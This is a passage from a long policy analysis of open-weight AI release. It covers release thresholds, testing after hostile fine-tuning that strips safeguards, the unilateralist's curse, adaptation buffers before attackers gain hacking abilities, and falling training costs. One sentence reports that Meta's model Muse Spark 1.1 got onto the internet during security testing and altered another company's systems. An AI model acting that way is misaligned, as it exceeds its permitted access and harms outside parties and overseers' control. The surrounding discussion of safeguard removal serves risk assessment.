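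Most countries cannot train a frontier model themselves, but they can rent access from abroad or adapt an open-weight model. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research showing that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs and that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance.

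Gomes also argues that restriction would push people towards smuggled hardware and unsupervised services, where nobody can see what they are doing. He cites a ring that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools, but neither shows that withholding weights leads to more misuse. He concedes that the openness that gives poorer countries independence also lets people strip out safeguards. He proposes checks built into chips, under an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

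Open weights also redistribute less power than their supporters sometimes suggest. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models themselves, agrees with earlier critics that releases rarely spread control over profits or decisions. Users do gain privacy and a model that does not change without their consent. Countries similarly gain a capability that trails the frontier, which Woodward and Rogoyski call "a floor, not parity". Even that floor depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights.

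The case for openness is therefore strong for ordinary models and much weaker for the most dangerous abilities. To be independent, a country needs a model for its hospitals and ministries, but it doesn't need one that helps people make pandemic weapons. The two are hard to separate when the same weights have both abilities.

### Commercial interests

Almost everyone in this argument has money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to them. Meta and Mistral have published their own open models, Hugging Face distributes them, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that might otherwise pay a closed developer. The signatories also defended distillation, which helps companies catch up with closed developers.

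The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three most prominent absentees at the launch, would gain the most from a crackdown. Woodward and Rogoyski note that two leading closed developers were arguing the opposite in Washington that same week, and cite reporting on approaches by OpenAI and Anthropic about Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI and Google later signed, but this did not commit them to publishing anything. Ng, who is promoting his own agent that runs on open models, accuses closed developers of stoking fear to win favourable rules. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but says this was never his aim and that Anthropic has never asked for a ban.

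A company's statements deserve more trust when they go against its own interest. Hugging Face depends on open models, but it declined to use the attack as an argument against safeguards on closed ones. Anthropic sells closed models, but it published the finding that its own public models can build exploits from patches once their safeguards are off.

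## The view that dangerous models should not be released as open weights

Many researchers and some AI companies accept most of the case for open weights but still want developers to withhold the few models that could seriously help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave an early statement of this view in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They thought that publishing models had so far brought large net benefits, and that existing models were arguably not capable enough to enable the most extreme harms. But they expected that some models would soon be too risky to publish, "at least initially", though these might become safe to publish once society had better defences.

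### Few decisions, and no second chance

Only the few companies that can afford to train a frontier model decide whether to publish one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 effectively tied with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as the best open-weight model on a widely used index of nine tests. Two companies' decisions had therefore determined the capability of the best model anyone could download, and a government that wanted to influence those decisions would have needed to deal with only two boards of directors.

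The two possible mistakes also have unequal consequences. A developer who wrongly withholds a model can publish it a month later, but one who wrongly publishes it can't take it back. In simple form, a delay is worthwhile when:

*chance that the delay reveals a danger × harm avoided > benefits lost during the delay*

Holding back a model prevents only the harm that nobody could have done with another available model. That harm is close to zero for most releases, so the developer may as well publish. But if a model is well ahead of every other open one, even a small chance of discovering a serious danger could justify waiting a few weeks.

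Developers of closed models can also restrict an ability to approved users, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their access schemes for hacking. Published weights become available to hobbyists, criminal gangs and foreign intelligence services at the same time, and Tse and colleagues point out that the developer cannot choose who gets them.

### Amodei's position

Few people who hold this view want to ban all open-weight models. In his reply to the July letter, which Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the compute needed to run them. He also opposed forbidding American companies to use Chinese models, because that would not stop criminals from using them.

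Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain military superiority or repress its own people. Open weights make little difference to this risk, because the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to an army. To keep such a government from getting ahead, he wants tighter controls on advanced chips and a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

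Amodei's second worry is misuse, so he wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model reliably pursues the goals its developers intended). He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He wants to use the results to judge whether open models are more dangerous, rather than assume an answer in advance. Testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. Amodei thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China also has an interest in preventing them.

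A mandatory test achieves little unless failing it has consequences. MacCarthy calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea" but wants the government to ban each model that fails the test. Most developers would not face a ban under this proposal.

### Brockman's warning

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a more urgent warning in *The Defender's Window* on 17 August 2026. OpenAI had begun that year to release its strongest hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders. He wrote that other companies had since published open-weight models that were only a few months behind. He expected the next one, due at the end of August, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He didn't name the model, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* noted that his post linked to GLM-5.3.

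Brockman urged organisations to immediately let AI agents look for weaknesses in their systems. He mostly recommended OpenAI's own products, though he acknowledged that there were competitors. He did not call for a ban or ask Z.AI to keep the weights private.

Z.AI's test results gave him some grounds for concern. On ExploitBench, which measures attacks on well-protected software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and over 76% for the best closed models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may have been excessive, because American and British government testers had found in July that Kimi K3 could not run code of an attacker's choosing in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. But Kimi K3 was much weaker at exploitation than GLM-5.3. By October, GLM-5.3 was building working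 exploits from Firefox repairs in Epoch AI's experiment.

### How a release threshold would work

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, have proposed a system of tiers in which they expect most models to remain open. Government AI safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure to define dangerous levels of capability and how to test for them. If a model exceeded those levels but was useful for science, researchers would need approval to download it, much as they do for medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it on a controlled system without receiving the weights. The controlled system looks safer, given how quickly LLaMA 1 leaked from the researchers Meta had approved. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any form of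 open access.

**Which capabilities to test.** Testers start from a harm and ask which abilities an attacker would most need from a model to cause it. Tse and colleagues list hacking, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control over AI. The American company Thinking Machines tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small for knowledge of weapons and hacking and for the ability to use that knowledge in realistic settings. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release.

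The results of pre-release tests mean little unless the testers specify an attacker, because advice that is useless to a novice may be what a trained microbiologist needs. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that testers write down beforehand the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time.

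**Testing after hostile fine-tuning.** Testers can train a copy of an open-weight model to comply with harmful requests, then repeat the tests and compare the results. Thinking Machines did this and found that the altered models gave no more help with weapons or hacking than open-weight models that people could already download. This method answers some critics' objection that testing an open-weight model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies to the same objection that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, but this is a weak answer because the developer of a closed model has a chance of noticing.

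A tougher test would also try to teach the copy dangerous skills, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported results from hostile fine-tuning before release. They also found no standard procedure for such tests, so a developer could choose an easy version and pass.

**What counts as failing.** Thinking Machines asked whether its models would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This is a test of marginal risk, so one dangerous release makes it easier for every later model to pass. Tse and colleagues also compare a model with existing ones, but they add fixed red lines. Under their framework, a developer publishes green-zone models, releases yellow-zone models in stages or only to vetted users, and suspends the release of red-zone models.

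Tse and colleagues would set the limits lower for open weights than for closed models, because the developer loses its other safeguards on release. The limits would also depend on society's defences. A model too dangerous to release today might be acceptable once companies that make DNA to order screen requests more carefully. They recommend overall judgement instead of a formula, so two competent assessors could put the same model in different zones.

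The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. The developer of a closed model in this position can still offer it to customers behind safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such protection after publication. If developers have to prove that their models are safe, some harmless ones will stay closed, though they can be released later. If regulators have to prove danger instead, some dangerous models will be released, and a developer cannot recall published weights.

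### Skills gained after release

A model might pass every test and become dangerous through later training. Z.AI, for example, made GLM-5.3 solely by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but it scored only 24.4% on ExploitBench, less than half of GLM-5.3's later score. If there had been a 50% limit for release, GLM-5.2 would have passed easily, and further training would then have taken it over the limit.

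Drawing on Z.AI's own description of the model, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking abilities grew faster than the company expected. Z.AI had trained it to find flaws, but its ability to exploit them improved far more.

Seger and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2023 and wanted risk assessments to consider how others might fine-tune a model. Tse and colleagues want testers to estimate the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights. Developers could also leave a margin for later improvement:

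*tested capability + likely gain from later training < release limit*

How much further training is likely to improve a released model depends on who does it. Z.AI used AI agents to build large numbers of simulated workspaces for training GLM-5.3. Most criminals could not do this, but a rival laboratory or a government easily could. A safety margin large enough to allow for such actors would keep many useful models closed. A smaller margin might still protect against ordinary criminals, unless somebody with more resources published an improved copy that they could use.

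### Who decides

At present, developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model's weights. Many have published policies that commit them to extra precautions if a model crosses a threshold they have defined. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object that nobody outside the company oversees the decision to release. Their example is gpt-oss, which OpenAI judged by its own framework before releasing it.

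MacCarthy reports that the US government's voluntary review programme for new models apparently excludes open-weight ones. He finds this hard to justify in Meta's case. During security testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of that model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which would apparently exempt it from the review.

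A threshold could also protect established companies from competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. Lower limits for open weights give this accusation some basis, since a closed developer could sell an ability that an open competitor was forbidden to publish. Rich companies can also afford extensive testing more easily.

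But Z.AI, which would bear some of this burden, co-wrote the framework that recommends lower limits. Under the framework, models well below the frontier would also need only simplified checks, so most small developers would have little to do. Leaving the thresholds to public institutes, as Özcan and colleagues suggest, would reduce the risk that leading companies write the rules in their own favour. Closed developers would still have the advantage of keeping their safeguards.

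### One developer who disagrees

The hardest problem for this view is that one developer can undo everyone else's restraint. If several companies have equally dangerous models and all but one withhold them, people who want to misuse such a model can download the remaining one. Suppose that *n* companies decide independently, and that each has a probability *p* of publishing:

*chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

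If each company independently has a 10% chance of publishing a dangerous model's weights, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three companies and 65% with ten. Even if none is reckless and all estimate the danger honestly but imperfectly, the one with the most optimistic estimate publishes. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The case for withholding weights therefore also depends on there being few frontier developers.

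Companies already differ in this way. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Özcan and colleagues contrast Anthropic with DeepSeek, which published an updated R1 that did better on general tests. Those tests did not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4. Petropoulos and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable safety evaluations.

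Developers who take the danger seriously can disagree about how widely to release a model. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, after a two-week delay, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still restricting access to their best hacking models.

Supporters of thresholds therefore need an agreement that covers every company able to build such a model, including those in China. MacCarthy would let foreign models into the American market only if they passed American safety tests, which would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to comply. He also notes that the American and Chinese governments already cooperate against online child abuse networks and scam centres, and that they had scheduled talks on AI safety to begin in September 2026. The two governments would probably find it easier to agree on models that could help cause a pandemic than on hacking models, because a pandemic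 would threaten both countries, while each might want hacking models for its own intelligence services.

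## The view that restriction can only buy time

If one company can undo everyone else's restraint, withholding weights will eventually stop working. Some people accept this but still want developers to hold dangerous models back for a while so that everyone else can prepare. Helen Toner stated this view most clearly in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025).

Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that AI could soon help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons, but she rejects the conclusion that governments must therefore stop such models from ever spreading. Building the most capable model takes more compute every year, so a government concerned with the frontier can watch a few enormous data centres. But to stop novices from hacking a power grid, it has to restrict a fixed level of ability, and the compute needed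 to reach any given level keeps falling. Toner writes that a task that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

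Toner uses "adaptation buffer" for the period that starts when people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do and ends when that capability is widely available. Developers can lengthen it by delaying open releases, and testers by spotting dangers earlier. Toner wants governments to use this time to build defences, many of which don't involve AI, such as helping infrastructure operators rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She warns that the buffer may still be too short, for instance if someone finds a way to greatly improve the hacking ability of models that are already widely available, as Z.AI later did with GLM-5.2.

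A year earlier, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who gets advanced AI becomes less feasible as more companies develop it.

Toner suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, which she supports. Seger and colleagues, who wanted some models withheld "at least initially", fit that description.

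### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a buffer exists at all. In their model, a developer spends an amount *i* on training compute and gets a model with performance *p*:

*p = fₐ(fₕ(i))*

Here *fₕ* converts money into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while *fₐ* converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms. Both improvements let developers reach a given performance for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and get more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

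Suppose a giant company, a mid-sized firm and an individual each spend a constant amount, and at first none of them can build a model with some dangerous ability. As efficiency improves, the giant company becomes able to build one first, then the mid-sized firm, and eventually the individual. By then the giant company can build models with abilities that the other two can't match. In reality, the largest companies have also increased their spending faster than everyone else, which widens their lead.

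The richest developers therefore usually encounter new dangers first, and Pilz and colleagues want them to warn governments and use their better models for defence before others catch up. In software, a stronger model might find flaws before a weaker one can exploit them. The lead helps less where extra performance stops being useful, because followers then catch up. It also helps less in fields that favour the attacker. Even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one.

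The three-actor example assumes that people can use only models they have trained themselves. With open weights, the individual does not have to wait until training is cheap enough for one person, only until one well-funded company trains a model with the ability and publishes its weights, as Moonshot AI and Z.AI have done with each new generation. The time defenders have then depends on how far the best open developer trails the leader, and that lag is much shorter than the one between a giant company and a hobbyist. Pilz and colleagues therefore advise developers to share the weights of advanced models only with responsible researchers.

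### The call to prepare

On 22 June 2026 the US National Security Agency published the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026), which carries the names of senior cyber security officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The officials expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They asked executives to use the remaining time to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install software fixes faster, deal with software that its maker no longer supports, tighten access and rehearse their response to break-ins. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

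Uren takes the statement as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking models from criminals. The officials mention neither open weights nor restrictions on models, so this is his inference. They do tell defenders to use AI, though US export controls had cut off access to two of Anthropic's best models at the time.

Some security researchers want governments to shift their effort from restricting access to AI models to securing the systems that attackers target. Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers can now avoid a provider's logging by downloading GLM-5.2. Saxe thinks the best response is to get AI to defenders and their suppliers quickly, even if that also gives some attackers access to closed models.

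A software developer who writes as jyn reached a similar conclusion in September 2026, after Z.AI released a smaller version of GLM-5.3 that runs on hardware costing roughly $5,000 to $15,000. jyn expected an open-weight model as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra within a year. jyn argues that AI can already find and fix flaws quickly, but that installing the repairs is slow because critical systems often need a site visit or a carefully staged update. jyn thinks that banning the weights would achieve almost nothing and that limiting chip sales would delay such a model only slightly. jyn instead calls for money for hospitals and local governments, and for deadlines by which organisations must fix the flaws they know about.

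### A worked example

A small model shows when a delay helps. The figures are an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability today. Let *L* be the number of months until an open-weight model matches it, and *D* the number of months defenders need to protect themselves, starting today:

*exposed period = D − L if D is larger than L, otherwise zero*

Some attackers won't wait for the open-weight model, because they can steal the weights, distil the closed model or buy access through resold accounts. The NSA (2026) and two other US agencies warned in September of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese AI companies, and an article on longform.social says that a few unauthorised users reportedly got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. If attackers get the ability by such a route after *A* months, *A* replaces *L* for them.

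The table sets *A* at one month and *L* at six months, which is close to the estimate for hacking in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For the software flaw, *D* is about 43 days, which Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* gives as the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are exploiting. The values of *D* for the hospital and the vaccine are assumptions, as is the use of the same *L* for biology.

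| Case | *D* (months) | Exposed with no delay | Exposed when *L* = 6 | Exposed to early attackers, *A* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Old hospital system | 36 | 36 | 30 | 35 |
| Vaccine | 12 | 12 | 6 | 11 |

Six months is more than enough for the software flaw. But the delay covers only flaws that defenders can find and fix in that time, not exploits that attackers build from later repairs. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant repair, according to *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that building an exploit from a repair took less than two days in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3. They suspect that even weekly browser updates are too slow. Software makers therefore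 have to update faster or keep repairs private until they can ship them.

The hospital gains six months out of 36. Doubling the delay would still leave it exposed for two years, so reducing *D* would help more. Xiao and colleagues note that medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows and software that only the vendor can change. If the hospital can't replace such a system for three years but can take it off the internet within a month, disconnecting it achieves more than any delay the industry is likely to agree on.

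The vaccine row is too optimistic because it holds only if scientists know which pathogen to prepare for. A software company can use a restricted model to look for the same flaws an attacker would find, but vaccine makers can't prepare for every virus that someone might design. If they don't learn which virus they are facing until people fall ill, they will still need the full 12 months, however long the weights stayed private. The delay would still help with general preparations, such as Toner's stockpiles and DNA screening, or drugs that work against many viruses.

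If early attackers account for a fifth of the expected harm, the average exposure in the vaccine row, weighted by expected harm, is 7 months (0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 6). But this average is a poor guide in biology because a single early attacker could start a pandemic.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, replaces these fixed months with probabilities. Chosen defenders get the model first, and finish protecting themselves at an average rate of *d* per year. Attackers find a substitute at a rate of *a* per year, and the public release comes after *t* years:

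*chance that defenders finish first = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)t))*

In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average (*d* = 0.5), attackers take three months (*a* = 4), and the head start lasts a year. The defenders' chance of finishing in time is 11%, and an unlimited head start would barely improve it. Commey therefore wants developers to tie a release to milestones, such as tested repairs and protected systems, rather than to a date. However, a rival developer may publish before defenders reach those milestones.

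### How a delay goes to waste

The worked example assumes that defenders start at once. If they start *W* months late, the exposed period becomes *W + D − L*. If they wait until the open-weight model arrives, it is *D*, the same as if nobody had withheld anything.

Often people know about a flaw and still don't fix it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses Mythos Preview to find flaws before attackers do. Five months into the project, VulnCheck counted 202 flaws that software maintainers had fixed and 2,096 that had been reported to them but not confirmed as fixed. Aspen Digital reports that several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly because they lacked the people to design fixes. The median time to resolve a flaw on the government's list had also risen from 32 days to 43. On these numbers, a longer delay would do less good than paying more people to write and install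 fixes.

Defenders also lose the benefit of the delay if the restriction applies to them. Saxe complained in June that defenders couldn't use Mythos while attackers could download GLM-5.2. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a whole country facing the same problem when high prices or another government's export controls keep its defenders from using models as good as its adversaries'. In Commey's model, restriction gives well-resourced attackers an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do. Restriction still delays amateurs, who have few other ways to get a comparable model. Whether to restrict then depends on which group of attackers would do more harm, which Commey lists among the things nobody has measured.

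A restriction can also hide the danger from people who should be preparing for it. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, an unnamed security researcher describes using frontier models to track how abilities such as finding flaws and manipulating people are developing. The researcher fears that restrictions will leave defenders with fewer ways to see what is coming. Keeping security flaws secret has a similar effect. Anthropic follows the industry convention of waiting 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a repair if one comes sooner, and acknowledges that the public record therefore lags behind what its models can do. Developers can reduce the problem by publishing test results without the details an attacker would need.

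### Too short to matter, or self-fulfilling

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, doubts that the delay achieved much even in cybersecurity. In early autumn he wrote that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of much change. A wave of critical flaws nicknamed "Black October" followed. Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but he was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" described the expensive changes software companies faced.

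The low level of visible harm in the weeks after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence for Lambert's original claim. Z.AI published the weights almost five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and defenders had spent those months looking for flaws and fixing some of them. Little visible harm in September could mean that the model was less dangerous than people feared or that the delay had worked, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the weights had been released in April.

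The opposite objection is that people who accept the spread of dangerous models help cause it. One reader of Toner's essay asked why governments shouldn't slow AI down if they can coordinate at all, and another worried that they might be unable to return to nonproliferation later. *L* does depend partly on what people decide. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that attackers already have powerful open-weight models and recommends that American companies publish more of their own. If one of those companies published a model more capable than the best Chinese ones, the delay would become shorter for everybody.

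Özcan and colleagues reply that preparing for misuse is "not a concession to failure", provided that it reinforces efforts to govern AI and doesn't replace them. Toner agrees that some restriction is worthwhile, as do Pilz and colleagues, who want governments to be able to limit the spread of abilities that heavily favour attackers. That exception matters most for pandemic weapons, because defenders need the most time and can do the least in advance. A government that has given up on containing hacking models would still have good reason to keep the weights of models that could help create pandemic weapons private for as long as it can.

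## What it takes to build or run a capable model from public materials

How long withholding a model's weights delays outsiders depends partly on how quickly they can build a similar model themselves. If published papers and code were enough, as Andreessen assumes, the delay would be very short. One famous case seems to support him.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the two middle versions in May and August. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, dated 20 August, noted that nobody had published a model of the largest size, but the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

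Within days two master's students at Brown University published their own version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience of language modelling. OpenAI had kept its training data private, so the students collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then removed duplicates and very short texts. They adapted code that another group had published for a similar model. Their model predicted text about as well as the original on most test datasets. Training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google donated. OpenAI published its own largest version on 5 November, and its *GPT-2 1.5B release* presents the handling of GPT-2 as a test case for staged release.

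Withholding GPT-2 therefore kept a model of its size from the public for about six months. Since then the cost of building one has fallen sharply. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, has rebuilt it several times, most recently in a public project called nanochat (Willison, 2025). He estimates that the original training run cost about $43,000, and that by January 2026 he could beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* describes an earlier attempt. The fastest nanochat run listed by RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, took 1.65 hours in March 2026.

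| Date | Training run | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| August 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen | not stated | $50,000 |
| 2024 | Karpathy | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | nanochat | 12 hours | $288 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 3 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | 1.65 hours | $40 |

The October and March costs assume that a server with eight H100 chips rents for $24 an hour. Karpathy calculates that the cost fell 600-fold in the seven years to January, or about 2.5-fold a year. Progress was faster in a contest to train the smallest version of GPT-2, studied by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The contest's 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. METR warns that training such a small model is probably very different from training one with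 more than 100 billion parameters.

### What a frontier model costs

Karpathy's January run took about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, according to a copy of the project's leaderboard on Mintlify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, more than two million times as many. At the price Karpathy paid per operation, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $170 million.

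This covers only the final training run, but a developer also has to find out what to train. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. Someone who copies a finished recipe can skip many of these experiments, but leading companies don't publish their full recipes.

Leading AI companies also use far more hardware than an outsider could assemble. Karpathy used eight H100s, while OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly half of them for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.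 A one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about half the power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, costs $38 billion up front.

Staff are expensive too. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

A company can get fairly close to the frontier while spending much less than the leading developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, yet both Chinese companies publish strong models. But both spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so the cost of a final run understates what another company would have to spend to match them.

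### How fast the cost falls

Suppose that reaching some fixed level of capability costs *C₀* today, and that this cost falls by a factor of *k* each year. After *t* years it is:

*C(t) = C₀ ÷ kᵗ*

Published estimates of *k* vary widely. They usually measure compute rather than money, so cheaper chips would make the cost fall somewhat faster. The newest overview, *The Closing Window* (August 2026), gives a range of 3 to 60. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) got either 16 or 60 from the same data, depending on how it averaged the results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about 10 but called its method quite unreliable.

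Take a model that costs $100 million to train today. If *k* is 10, the same capability costs $10 million after one year, $1 million after two and $10,000 after four. More generally, someone with a budget *B* has to wait:

*t = log(C₀ ÷ B) ÷ log k*

The table gives this waiting time in years for Epoch AI's best guess, both ends of its range, and the figure of 2.5 that Karpathy found for GPT-2.

| Budget | *k* = 2 | *k* = 2.5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 50 |
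|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $1 million | 6.6 | 5.0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| $10,000 | 13.3 | 10.1 | 4 | 2.4 |

An individual with $10,000 might therefore be able to train today's $100 million model a little over two years from now, or not for more than thirteen. That range is too wide to base policy on a single estimate, but even in the slowest case the individual eventually succeeds. *The Closing Window* concludes that if the trend continued until one gaming chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments probably couldn't control such models by controlling compute.

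Someone working alone with public materials may have to wait longer than the middle of the range suggests. Epoch AI argues that much of the measured progress has come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Leading developers spend billions of dollars on data and keep most of that data private, so outsiders don't get the full benefit. Some of the progress also comes from training on the outputs of stronger models, which an outsider can do only if a stronger model is available.

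Some improvements also save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: a switch from an older network design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older design at 10¹⁵ operations, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds generally, *k* shrinks as the training run gets smaller, and the last steps towards a $10,000 model take longer than the first. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and the paper extrapolates to runs 100,000 times larger.

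Other errors would make estimates of progress too low. Most estimates leave out much of the improvement in post-training because companies publish little about how much compute they use for it. MIRI tried to include post-training, which may be one reason its figures are higher.

### Why an old model is a poor guide to the newest

The formula applies to a fixed level of capability, but frontier models keep improving. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued for four years and *k* stayed at 10, an individual could then train the equivalent of today's $100 million model for $10,000. Frontier developers would be using 625 times as much compute as today, with methods 10,000 times as efficient. Matching their new models with today's methods would take about six million times the compute used for today's frontier models.

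Anyone with $73 can now build GPT-2, which OpenAI once thought too risky to publish, but the model is seven years old and can barely hold a conversation. The two students who replicated it in 2019 succeeded because a donation could then cover the cost of training a frontier model. A donation would have to be far larger to do that today.

This is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Toner argued, an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, not the newest one.

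### Starting from someone else's weights

Few people who want a capable model would train one from scratch. They can download and improve one that someone else has already trained, which lets them skip pre-training, the most expensive stage.

GLM-5.3 shows how much post-training can improve a model. It scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws, and according to Z.AI's model card, published with the weights, "every gain comes from post-training". Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) reported that the company was betting on better coding and cybersecurity without a larger underlying model.

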